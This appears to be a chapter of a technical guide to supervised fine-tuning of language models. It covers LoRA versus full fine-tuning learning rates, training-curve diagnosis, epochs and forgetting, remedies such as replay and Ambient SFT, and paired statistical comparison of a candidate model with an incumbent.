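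The rule may be less reliable for a team starting from a raw base model, because at least some of the models used to study it were already post-trained. A raw base model has more to learn, including the chat format and when to stop. To test whether the rule carried over to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen models with 30, 80 and 235 billion weights. The best LoRA rate for the smallest was 0.001 in 13 of 16 cases, but all three were Instruct releases, which are already post-trained. The nine dense models are listed as base models, yet the untuned 8-billion-weight ones scored 78% on IFEval. Raw base models rarely follow instructions that well, so these were probably post-trained too.

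### Results from raw base models

Thinking Machines' experiments did include raw base models. They swept the learning rate for 14 Llama and Qwen models on the Tülu 3 data and found the best LoRA rate to be 9.8 times the best full fine-tuning rate. (O'Neill and colleagues describe this result as coming from a single model size, which is wrong.)

The ratios of 10 and 33 may be compatible, because neighbouring rates in the Baseten grid differ by about a factor of three. If each true optimum is closer to the winning rate than to its neighbours, the ratio could be anything from 10 to 100. The length of the runs may also contribute to the difference. Because $B$ starts at zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect at first, and LoRA learns slowly until $B$ has grown. Thinking Machines suggest a ratio of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps, and Baseten's runs with batches of 64 had only 78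 steps.

The ratio also depends on how the software sets up LoRA. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), Chen, Villar and Hayou initialized $B$ randomly and $A$ to zero, and used a fixed multiplier in place of $\alpha/r$. The best LoRA rate then matched the best rate for full fine-tuning. With the usual initialization and a multiplier of $1/r$, it was more than ten times higher. A team should therefore check its library's initialization and multiplier before copying a published LoRA rate.

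Thinking Machines' *SL hyperparams* turns the company's sweeps into a formula for the rate,

$$\eta=0.00005\times M\times\left(\frac{2000}{H}\right)^{P}$$

where $M$ is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning, $H$ is the model's width, and $P$ is 0.0775 for Qwen and 0.781 for Llama. For a width of 4,096, typical of an 8-billion-weight model, the LoRA rate is 0.00047 for Qwen and 0.00029 for Llama. Both are well below Baseten's 0.001, partly because Thinking Machines used a constant schedule.

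### Learning rates in published recipes

Large recipes, such as Rufus-Air and those in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), use full fine-tuning with learning rates close to Baseten's 0.00003. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a smaller run that closely resembles the illustration. It used about 61,000 examples and 478 steps, with 15 steps of warm-up.

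| Recipe | Starting model | Peak rate | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Raw base, 106 billion weights | 0.00005 | 4,096 examples |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | After mid-training, 8 and 32 billion | 0.00004 | 64 packed sequences |
| *Beyond Distribution Matching* | Raw base, 4 billion | 0.00002 | 128 examples |
| *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* | Raw base, 35 billion, and post-trained, 27 billion | 0.00001 | 64 sequences |

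Chang and colleagues chose their peak learning rate after a sweep with smaller batches. Training was consistently unstable at peaks of 0.0003 and 0.0005, while the loss fell steadily at 0.0001 or less. Baseten's 0.001 is consistent with these results because it applies only to LoRA. Full fine-tuning applies the rate directly to every weight in $W$, whereas in LoRA a change to $B$ is multiplied by $\alpha/r$, which is 0.5 in Baseten's set-up, and by the small numbers in $A$ before it reaches $W$. Baseten's highest rate for full fine-tuning was 0.0001, so it didn't test the rates at which Rufus-Air's runs became unstable.

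The rates in these recipes worked but may not be the best. AMD's *Post-training workflows* suggests even lower values, 0.000005 to 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 to 0.0005 for LoRA. Careful sweeps can also disagree. For full fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 1B, Thinking Machines' formula gives 0.00005, while the tuned rates in Chen, Villar and Hayou's study of numerical precision work out to about 0.000004, although both used Tülu 3 data. Differences in batch size or in which weights were trainable might explain this. For a raw base model under the usual set-up, it is reasonable to expect the LoRA rate to be at least ten times the full fine-tuning rate, but the exact value has to be found by testing.

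### Choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning

A large dataset is the main reason to prefer full fine-tuning over LoRA. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning until the adapter ran out of capacity, and more slowly after that. As a rough estimate, they say a dataset contains about one bit of information per response token and a network can store about two bits per weight. The 21 million response tokens in the illustrative dataset would then need at most 10.5 million adapter weights, and a rank-64 adapter has 175 million. Rufus-Air's 27 billion response tokens would need 13.5 billion, far more than an ordinary adapter has.

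The estimate is crude because useful learning requires less than memorising every answer. Baseten (2025) found a similar result in a practical test, training a model to write clinical notes with about 1,000 output tokens per example. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks of 8 and above still matched it.

Batch size matters less. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as batches grew, and that a higher rank did not help, but both methods did best with small batches. For the 60,000 pairs, LoRA at rank 64 with batches of 32 or 64 is a good starting point, provided the team also trains any new chat markers. Full fine-tuning is worth its extra memory if a few thousandths of a nat in loss matter or the dataset is likely to grow to millions of examples.

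### A small sweep

A team can find a suitable rate with a few short runs:

1. Draw 10,000 of the 60,000 pairs at random and fix the batch size at 64, which gives 156 steps per run.
2. Train at five rates, such as 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 for LoRA, or 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00005 and 0.0001 for full fine-tuning. Each run needs its own complete warm-up and decay, because a long run stopped early never reaches the low rates at the end.
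3. Compare the validation losses. If the best rate is at either end of the range, add another beyond it.
4. Repeat the best two with a different random seed. If the order changes, take the lower rate, since short runs tend to favour larger steps than the final run needs.

Validation loss is good enough for this choice because everything else stays the same, though it is less reliable for comparing different models. The seven runs process 70,000 pairs, a little over half of the 120,000 in the final run.

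For full fine-tuning, TipSweep, a method from Chen, Villar and Hayou's work on precision, finds a learning rate with less compute. It tunes the rate while training only the last of the model's blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up the network. With a 32-bit master copy of the weights, the rate for the whole model is roughly the best last-block rate divided by the number of blocks. If the last block of a 32-block model did best at 0.001, the whole model would train at about 0.00003. Without a master copy, the divisor is the square root of the number of blocks. For a model with 6.7 billion weights, searching five rates this way took about half the GPU time of one full run.

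### Reading the training curves

During the run, the team should plot the training loss, the validation loss, the actual learning rate and the gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient. Many recipes, including Rufus-Air's, clip the norm at 1.0, so if a batch's gradient has a norm of 5, the software divides the gradient by 5. Clipping is mainly useful for limiting the damage from an occasional extreme batch. Clipping every step by the same factor would change little, because AdamW rescales the gradients anyway.

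The actual learning rate can differ from the planned one if the software miscounts the steps. Suppose it plans for 1,875 steps, including 94 of warm-up, but doesn't account for packing, which puts 16 pairs in each sequence while the batch stays at 64 sequences. The run then has only about 117 steps. Warm-up takes up 80% of them, and the learning rate is still close to its peak when training ends.

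von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide, links common curve shapes to their causes. The table combines that advice with faults from the studies above:

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss jumps around in the first few hundred steps | Warm-up too short or peak rate too high | Lengthen the warm-up, then lower the peak |
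| Loss falls, then climbs and stays high | Rate too high for this model | Divide the rate by three and restart |
| One spike to more than twice the recent average, with a large gradient norm | Corrupted or very unusual batch | Read the examples in that batch |
| Loss falls smoothly but very slowly | Rate too low, often a full fine-tuning rate left in place after a switch to LoRA | Raise the rate, by about ten times after such a switch |
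| Loss stays flat although the gradient norm is normal | Rounding removes the updates, or the scheduled rate is zero | Compare the weights before and after a step, and check for a master copy |
| Gradient norm is exactly zero | No tokens count in the loss, or no weights are trainable | Check the loss mask and the list of trainable weights |
| Loss stops improving long before the end, with a rate near zero | Schedule planned for too few steps | Recount the steps after packing |
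| Training loss drops suddenly at each new epoch | The model is seeing the same examples again | Nothing to repair, but check that held-out scores still improve |
| Training loss falls while validation loss rises | Overfitting | Stop earlier or add new examples |

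## How long to train and what the model forgets

During SFT, a model's answers can stay as good or even improve while validation loss rises, which would normally be a sign to stop training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, validation loss was lowest after one epoch, but human raters preferred the answers of models trained for longer, so the team used 16 epochs. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity on held-out text was a poor guide to answer quality, and they picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

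In the Baseten study, O'Neill and colleagues trained two 8-billion-weight models and a 1.7-billion-weight one on 5,000 examples for one, two, four and eight epochs, each as a separate run with its own learning-rate warm-up and decay. Validation loss always reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. But the judge model's scores, which measure fit to the customer's task, held steady or rose through eight epochs.

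### Why the loss can rise while the answers stay the same

The loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the reference token. If the software always picks the most probable token, the answer depends only on which token comes first. O'Neill and colleagues don't explain the divergence, but growing overconfidence probably accounts for much of it. Here is an invented example with ten held-out tokens:

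| Held-out tokens | Probability of reference token, epoch 2 | −log p | Probability, epoch 8 | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine where the model's first choice is the reference token | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| One where the model prefers another token | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Average of all ten | | 0.51 | | 0.70 |

At each of the ten positions, the model's top-ranked token is the same in both epochs, so the answer doesn't change, but the loss is 37% higher. If the tenth token is a harmless alternative, such as "Yes" for "Certainly", a judge will not penalize it. If it is an error, the answer was already wrong after two epochs.

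Extra epochs can even improve answers when the software samples tokens at random. The chance that all nine of the first group match the reference rises from 4% to 91%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues described a similar pattern in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), where the loss on new images rose while the error rate kept falling. Overconfidence is a problem if an application relies on the model's probabilities or needs varied answers.

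Validation loss is still a sound basis for choosing the learning rate. When O'Neill and colleagues compared runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size, those with lower loss generally had higher judged scores. A team should instead choose the number of epochs by testing the models' answers.

### Fresh and repeated examples

If overfitting begins after two epochs, a team can stop there or collect more data. O'Neill and colleagues compared runs that processed the same total number of examples, such as two passes over 5,000 examples and one pass over 10,000. Validation loss was lower with fresh examples than with repeated ones in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss by a further 5.9%.

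Even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, training for four epochs always gave a higher loss than the best shorter run. Two epochs over 15,000 examples usually gave the lowest loss. The benefit of adding examples depended on the task. Tripling the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the one-epoch loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, and the reductions were similar for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights.

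All of this evidence concerns validation loss, which the same study found to be a poor guide for choosing the number of epochs. The researchers also scored these models on their tasks, but with only 50 examples each, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. Fresh examples therefore probably give better answers too. Repeating data takes only extra compute, so a second epoch over the 60,000 illustrative pairs is a reasonable starting point. A third is justified only if it improves the answers.

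### Epochs in published recipes

Recent large recipes use few epochs. *Jais 3* used one epoch but repeated a few small, valuable datasets up to about six times. Yang and colleagues report that Nemotron-Cascade 2 did best after about 1.5 epochs, but they published no supporting data.

Chang and colleagues, who give the most detail, trained Rufus-Air for three epochs, or 7,112 steps. The training loss fell from 0.84 to 0.42 by the end of the first epoch, then stepped down to 0.38 and 0.34 as the data repeated. They tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on mathematics, science and instruction following. The scores flattened within the first epoch and then varied only within the noise.

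Their results table calls the SFT model "3799", although training ran past 7,100 steps, because they carried the checkpoint from step 3,799 into reinforcement learning. That was about 1.6 epochs into the run. They chose it from the flat part of the curves, so the last 47% of the steps had no effect on the released model. The learning rate at step 3,799 was still about half its peak. A run planned to end there would have completed the learning rate decay, and might have produced a slightly better checkpoint with less compute.

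The amount of training in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. LIMA's 15 epochs over 1,000 examples come to 15,000 example passes, a quarter of one epoch over the illustrative dataset.

### What forgetting is

Forgetting is a model's loss of abilities during fine-tuning. A lower benchmark score doesn't prove forgetting, because a model can keep the knowledge a test requires and still score worse.

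After SFT, an average of 13.8% of the Jais 3 models' answers in a stress test fell into endless repetition, up from 8.2% before SFT. The developers then briefly trained each model to prefer another token at the point where a loop began, which cut the rate to 1.2%. The 7-billion-weight model's average on Arabic benchmarks also rose by about two points, because it now finished some answers that it previously hadn't.

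A change in answer format can also lower the score, for instance if the model now explains its answer when the scoring program expects a single letter. To distinguish this from lost knowledge, a team can put worked examples in the prompt or compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. If the score recovers, the knowledge is still there.

Fine-tuning can also change how much the wording of an instruction matters. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, on 10,000 examples that all had the same instruction. Choi tested each model with several paraphrases of the instruction and defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of the scores. SFT reduced sensitivity by about 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. In the 8-billion-weight model,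 the change was not distinguishable from zero.

Lower sensitivity in this sense is an improvement, since users phrase the same request in many ways. But the measure can't distinguish a model that responds correctly to every paraphrase from one that ignores the instruction and always does the task it was trained on. The second model would fail if the instruction asked for something else, which IFEval tests. The result also depends on the scoring method. On a second task, SFT seemed to make the 8-billion-weight model more sensitive when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two allowed labels.

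### Which abilities decline

In about half of O'Neill and colleagues' combinations of model, method and task, the IFEval score fell as the number of epochs grew. The clearest case was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with full fine-tuning on customer-support data, whose score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Training on one customer's task also lowered the scores on every other customer's task, by 0.05 to 0.44 after eight epochs. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that most of the IFEval loss occurs however briefly a model is fine-tuned, and that extra epochs only add to it. The customer-support case doesn't fit this conclusion well, because the model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning and most of the drop came after the second epoch.

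Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite pattern in *Ambient LLMs*. They trained on 215,000 examples from Olmo 3's general instruction data. Between two and six epochs, the IFEval score rose from 71.0 to 80.8, while scores on all seven other benchmarks fell. Competition mathematics dropped from 37.3 to 30.0, and trivia recall from 63.7 to 59.2.

The two results are compatible if a model mainly loses abilities that its training data does not exercise. General instruction data contains many kinds of instruction, so training on it improves IFEval scores while other abilities decline. A customer's dataset repeats one kind of request, so training on it can weaken the ability to follow varied instructions, which the Baseten models already had. A team should therefore test the abilities that its own data leaves out.

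### Replaying general data

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of the old abilities back into each batch. The gradients from these examples oppose changes that would damage those abilities. Replay made up a quarter of the tokens in Jais 3's SFT, although its developers don't report a run without it.

A much smaller amount of replay may be enough. Ahmed (2026), in *Enemray*, adapted Google's Gemma 4 to Hassaniya, the Arabic variety of Mauritania, and mixed 273 general conversations into 46,259 Hassaniya ones. The general conversations make up 0.6% of the total but, because they are long, about 12% of the tokens. Ahmed drew them from the original model's behaviour. The model already assigns such text high probability, so training on it helps keep its behaviour close to the original instead of teaching it another model's style. Enemray kept most of its general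 abilities, but Ahmed also used adapters and other protective measures, so it is unclear how much the replay contributed.

Replay doesn't have to slow learning on the new text. Daras and colleagues adapted a model with 1.5 billion weights to five kinds of text, such as news and Python code. When they divided the updates between the original pretraining text and the new text, the loss on the new text was the same as or slightly lower than when they trained on the new text alone.

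A team that starts from a base model can replay pretraining text, or include mathematics, code and factual questions in the training mixture from the beginning. If it replays answers from its own earlier assistant, it risks passing on that assistant's faults.

### Changing the weights less

Other remedies keep the weights closer to their starting values. The simplest is a lower learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues trained one Qwen model on support data for eight epochs at a constant rate and compared it with a run whose rate decayed. Validation loss was almost the same, 0.13 and 0.14, but the IFEval score was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with decay. This single comparison suggests that a high rate late in training does damage that does not show up in validation loss.

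Keeping the weights too close to their original values prevents learning. Daras and colleagues tested L2-SP, a method that adds a penalty for the squared distance from the original weights. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it preserved knowledge and mathematics well, but the IFEval score rose only from 37.9 to 41.8, compared with 58.8 after ordinary SFT. When they used the penalty to train a reasoning model, most scores stayed close to those of the base model.

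*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, using Llama 2 models. Models trained with LoRA learned less than fully fine-tuned ones but kept more of their general reasoning ability. One explanation is that a low-rank adapter can change each weight matrix in only a few directions.

O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA did not reduce forgetting, as IFEval scores fell by similar amounts with LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA also matched full fine-tuning on their customers' tasks, so models trained with LoRA in the earlier study may have forgotten less mainly because they learned less. The two studies tested different abilities, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Saving memory during training is a better reason to use LoRA than preventing forgetting.

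A team can also reduce the change after training by averaging two checkpoints. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model is

$$\theta_a=\theta_0+a(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss on the old tasks rises with the square of the distance from $\theta_0$, and the loss on the new task with the square of the distance from $\theta_1$. With $a=0.7$, the model keeps $1-0.3^2$, or 91%, of the improvement on the new task but only $0.7^2$, or 49%, of the damage to the old ones. Real losses are less regular, but the example shows why a partial step back can be a good trade.

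Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that this kind of averaging gave the best compromise of the methods they compared, though they studied reinforcement learning instead of SFT. Ahmed used a related method for Enemray, training the base model on Hassaniya and adding 0.7 times the resulting weight change to the instruction-tuned version. The factor was fixed, so there is no evidence that 0.7 is better than other values. Averaging several late checkpoints from one run smooths out the jitter from noisy batches, but it is less useful against forgetting because those checkpoints have all forgotten much the same things.

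### Ambient SFT

Ambient SFT, which Daras and colleagues introduced in November 2026, constrains the model's predictions instead of its weights. A frozen copy of the original model acts as a teacher, but the fine-tuned model has to match only a blurred version of its predictions. The blurring uses temperature, a number $T$ that flattens a probability distribution by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The loss for one token $y$ after the context $c$ is

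$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid c)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(T)}_{\text{orig}}(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p^{(T)}_{\theta}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two flattened distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. At a very high temperature all distributions become nearly identical, so the second term vanishes, leaving ordinary SFT. At $T=1$ the model has to match the original's exact predictions, which would hold back much of what SFT is meant to change.

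An invented example shows what an intermediate temperature does. Suppose the text so far is "The sea was", and the original model considers three words:

| Model | "calm" | "rough" | "violet" | Penalty at T = 1 | Penalty at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to prefer "calm" | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned, has lost "violet" | 0.60 | 0.39999 | 0.00001 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

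At $T=1$, the penalty falls mainly on the model that has learned a clear preference, but at $T=2.5$ it is larger for the model that has almost eliminated a rare word. The method therefore lets the model change its first choice fairly freely but discourages it from forgetting unusual possibilities.

In practice, about three quarters of the updates use only the SFT loss and one quarter use only the matching term. This takes about 1.1 times the compute of ordinary SFT, plus memory for the second copy of the model. With LoRA, switching off the adapter gives the original predictions.

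Daras and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on about 21,000 examples, 1% of Olmo 3's instruction data. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, including a version with a separate temperature for each data source:

| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Ambient SFT | Ambient SFT, temperature per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.5 | 38.7 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.8 | 80.4 | 87.5 | 85.2 |
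| HumanEval+ (programming) | 93.1 | 82.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 78.8 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 77.2 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 24.8 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 70.7 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 56.2 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 76.1 | 71.4 | 72.0 | 71.5 |

Ambient SFT recovers most of what ordinary SFT loses. With one temperature for all the data, the trained model follows instructions less well than one trained with ordinary SFT, but setting the temperature by data source closes that gap. Results are similar for OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 base models.

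The reported average relative improvement of 8.0% to 20.3% over ordinary SFT overstates how much the models learned. By the same measure, the untuned 8-billion-weight model is 9.1% better than ordinary SFT and Ambient SFT is 10.2% better. On most of the eight benchmarks in the average, a model can score well without changing.

The matching updates also leave fewer updates for the SFT loss, so the model could be forgetting less partly because it learns less. The longer runs on 215,000 examples suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Between two and six epochs of Ambient SFT, the IFEval score rose from 63.8 to 73.4, while the other scores stayed within about two points. Ordinary SFT reached 71.0 after two epochs and then improved only as the other scores fell. Ambient SFT is very new, but it is worth trying when the dataset is small and the team can run more epochs.

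### Losses that reduce the weight of improbable tokens

Changing the SFT loss itself is another possibility. The usual loss, $-\log p$, gives the largest gradients to tokens that the model considers unlikely. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared it with alternatives such as $-p$, which multiplies each gradient by the token's probability:

| Probability of the correct token | Size of gradient with −log p | Size of gradient with −p |
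|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With $-p$, the model learns mostly from tokens it already finds plausible. This helps if the base model knows the subject well, because an improbable token is then often noise or an arbitrary choice of words. It hurts if the base model knows little, because the improbable tokens are the ones it has to learn. Li and colleagues tested tasks at both extremes and one in between:

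| Task and model | Average probability of training tokens before SFT | Score with −log p | Score with −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 0.50 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Reading words drawn with keyboard characters, Qwen2.5-7B | About 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as using $-p$ as the loss. In general instruction tuning, a judge model tended to rate the usual loss higher for a 3-billion-parameter model and $-p$ higher for a 14-billion-parameter one. A team can estimate which loss suits its model by measuring the average probability the base model assigns to the tokens in its training responses.

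These experiments measured accuracy on the target tasks but did not measure forgetting. Such losses may plausibly also reduce forgetting, since improbable tokens cause the largest changes to the model, but this needs to be tested separately.

With these losses, a raw base model might also never learn to end its responses. In the Tanzania example, the end-of-turn token started with a probability of 0.02. Its gradient would be 50 times smaller with $-p$, and a threshold of 0.2 would exclude it from training altogether. A team that wants to try one of these losses should keep the usual loss for the end-of-turn token and the other chat markers.

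## Measuring whether the candidate is better

Training leaves a team with many checkpoints, often from several runs. The team has to choose one as the candidate and find out whether it is better than the incumbent. Cheap tests can cover every checkpoint and weed out the failures, so that only a few go through the costly ones:

| Test | Run on | What it can decide | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
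| Validation loss | Every checkpoint | Which learning rate or batch size fits the held-out answers best | Whether an answer is correct, or which of two model families is better |
| Programmatic checks | Every checkpoint | Whether answers stop, have the right format and obey limits such as a word count | Whether the content is any good |
| Benchmarks | A few checkpoints | Whether knowledge, mathematics or programming has changed | Whether users will find the answers useful |
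| Comparisons by a judge model | Two or three finalists and the incumbent | Which model writes better open-ended answers, over thousands of prompts | Differences smaller than the judge's own errors |
| Human review | Candidate and incumbent | Whether the judge is right, and what kinds of mistake the candidate makes | Small differences, since people can read only a few hundred answers |

Programmatic checks come early because the faults they find distort all later results. A checkpoint that generates up to the length limit on 5% of prompts will do worse on benchmarks and with judges for that reason alone, so the team should fix the fault before running either. The tests for refusals and harmful behaviour in the next section run alongside these checks.

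### Development tests and final tests

If a team compares checkpoints on a test and keeps the best one, the winner's score will be too high, because the team has partly selected for luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winner will look about 2.3 points better than it is.

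The team therefore needs two sets of tests, one for development and one for the final comparison. It uses the development tests to choose checkpoints and settings, and can run them as often as it likes. It runs the final tests once, on the chosen candidate and the incumbent. If the candidate fails and the team changes the training data in response to particular final test questions, those questions become development tests and the team needs new final questions to replace them.

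It is easy to end up choosing a checkpoint and reporting its scores on the same benchmarks. Chang and colleagues did this with their SFT checkpoint, using AIME 2025 and 2026, GPQA, IFEval and IFBench for both. The bias is probably small, because they chose from a plateau instead of taking the top score. They also tuned the next stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning, against GPQA, so that stage's 5.3-point gain on GPQA is weaker evidence than a gain on a test they hadn't used.

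### Validation loss as a predictor of quality

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether models with lower loss give better answers, using 224 fine-tuned versions of two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama. The versions were trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning at various learning rates and batch sizes. Each version answered 200 held-out prompts from its own customer task, and a judge model scored the answers. Four versions could not be scored because they produced too much endless text, leaving 220.

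In the study, the rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.38 for the fully fine-tuned Qwen models to −0.88 for the Qwen models trained with LoRA. A value of −1 would mean that a lower loss always goes with a higher score, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated. Within individual datasets, the correlation was negative in 14 of 16 cases. In the other two it was near zero, and the eight runs in each had almost the same loss. Loss is therefore useful for separating suitable settings from poor ones, but not for ranking runs with nearly equal loss. The correlation could be weaker elsewhere, since these training answers had been revised until they passed the same evaluation.

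Loss is not a safe way to compare model families. O'Neill and colleagues tested nine models before fine-tuning and found that lower loss went with higher scores within each family, but the correlation across all nine was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but still scored worse. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison after fine-tuning, but the same problem probably remains because the families split text into different tokens, so their average losses per token measure different things. Loss is also a poor guide to the number of epochs, as the previous section explained, at least if SFT is the last stage of training.

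### When reinforcement learning comes next

A model that scores higher than another after SFT can end up worse after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights on mathematics, varying the examples and the number of epochs. They then trained the models further with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and averaged scores over seven mathematics benchmarks and 64 answers per question.

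With Mistral NeMo 12B, the score after SFT kept rising for up to four epochs, but the final score, measured after reinforcement learning, stopped improving after two. With the Qwen3 4B base model, SFT raised the score substantially, but the final score fell as SFT went on. Training on the shortest solutions gave quick gains after SFT but a significantly lower final score than training on randomly chosen ones. In one set of Llama runs, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

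Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out examples. The other is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 samples has a pass@1 of 1.6% on that problem but a pass@64 of 69%. Reinforcement learning can build on such occasional successes. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first has the better pass@1, 50% against 40%, but the second has a pass@64 of nearly 100% and far more to gain from further training.

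These are the rank correlations between the predicted and the actual final scores:

| What varied in SFT | Model | Predicted from pass@1 | From held-out loss | From pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | Not usable | 0.94 |
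| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | Not usable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss isn't usable for comparing models trained on different datasets, because each model has an advantage on held-out examples that resemble its training data. Pass@64 needs at least 64 answers per problem, and it means little on multiple-choice questions, where 64 guesses will almost always include the right option.

The score after SFT is still a fair predictor, with correlations around 0.7 to 0.8. The study covers only mathematics and one reinforcement-learning method, and two of its three starting models were already instruction-tuned. But a team planning reinforcement learning should still treat a rising validation loss as a warning, even if the answers look good. It should also keep a few SFT checkpoints, not only the highest-scoring one.

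### Comparing two models on the same prompts

The candidate and the incumbent should answer the same prompts. If they answer different ones, a difference in score could mean only that one set was easier. For each prompt, the paired difference is +1 if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes, and 0 if they have the same result. If a share $p$ of prompts changes and gains roughly balance losses, the differences have a variance of about $p$. With $n$ prompts, the standard error of the average difference is therefore $\sqrt{p/n}$. If 20% of 500 prompts change, the 95% margin is

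$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{500}}=0.039$$

or 3.9 points. Suppose 55 prompts go from fail to pass and 45 go from pass to fail. The candidate is 2 points ahead, but the interval runs from −1.9 to +5.9, so it could be slightly worse or clearly better. If both models pass about 70% of prompts and the team treats their scores as independent, the margin is 5.7 points, which wastes much of the information in the test.

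The number of changed prompts is worth reporting in itself. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals on 1,707 model-task pairs. The median share of changed items was 12%, about five times the net difference in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. Fine-tuning on new data will often change a model more than compression does, so a team should measure $p$ on its own models before deciding how many prompts it needs.

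The formula assumes that prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one question give less information than ten different questions, because a model tends to get all or none of the rewordings right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such groups nearly doubled the standard error on a test of 250 questions, each asked in ten languages, and tripled it on a reading test. Calculating the standard error from whole groups corrects for this. Many teams evidently make this mistake or a similar one, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

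Testing on many benchmarks also produces false alarms. If a candidate is equal to the incumbent on 12 independent benchmarks, there is a 46% chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

### Showing that the candidate is not worse

A small test rarely detects a difference between two models, so failing to find one doesn't show that they are equal. A team that wants to release a cheaper or safer model often needs to show that it is not meaningfully worse, which *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) treats as a noninferiority test. The team first sets a margin $m$, the largest drop in performance it would accept. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of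 a round number, and fixing it before seeing the data.

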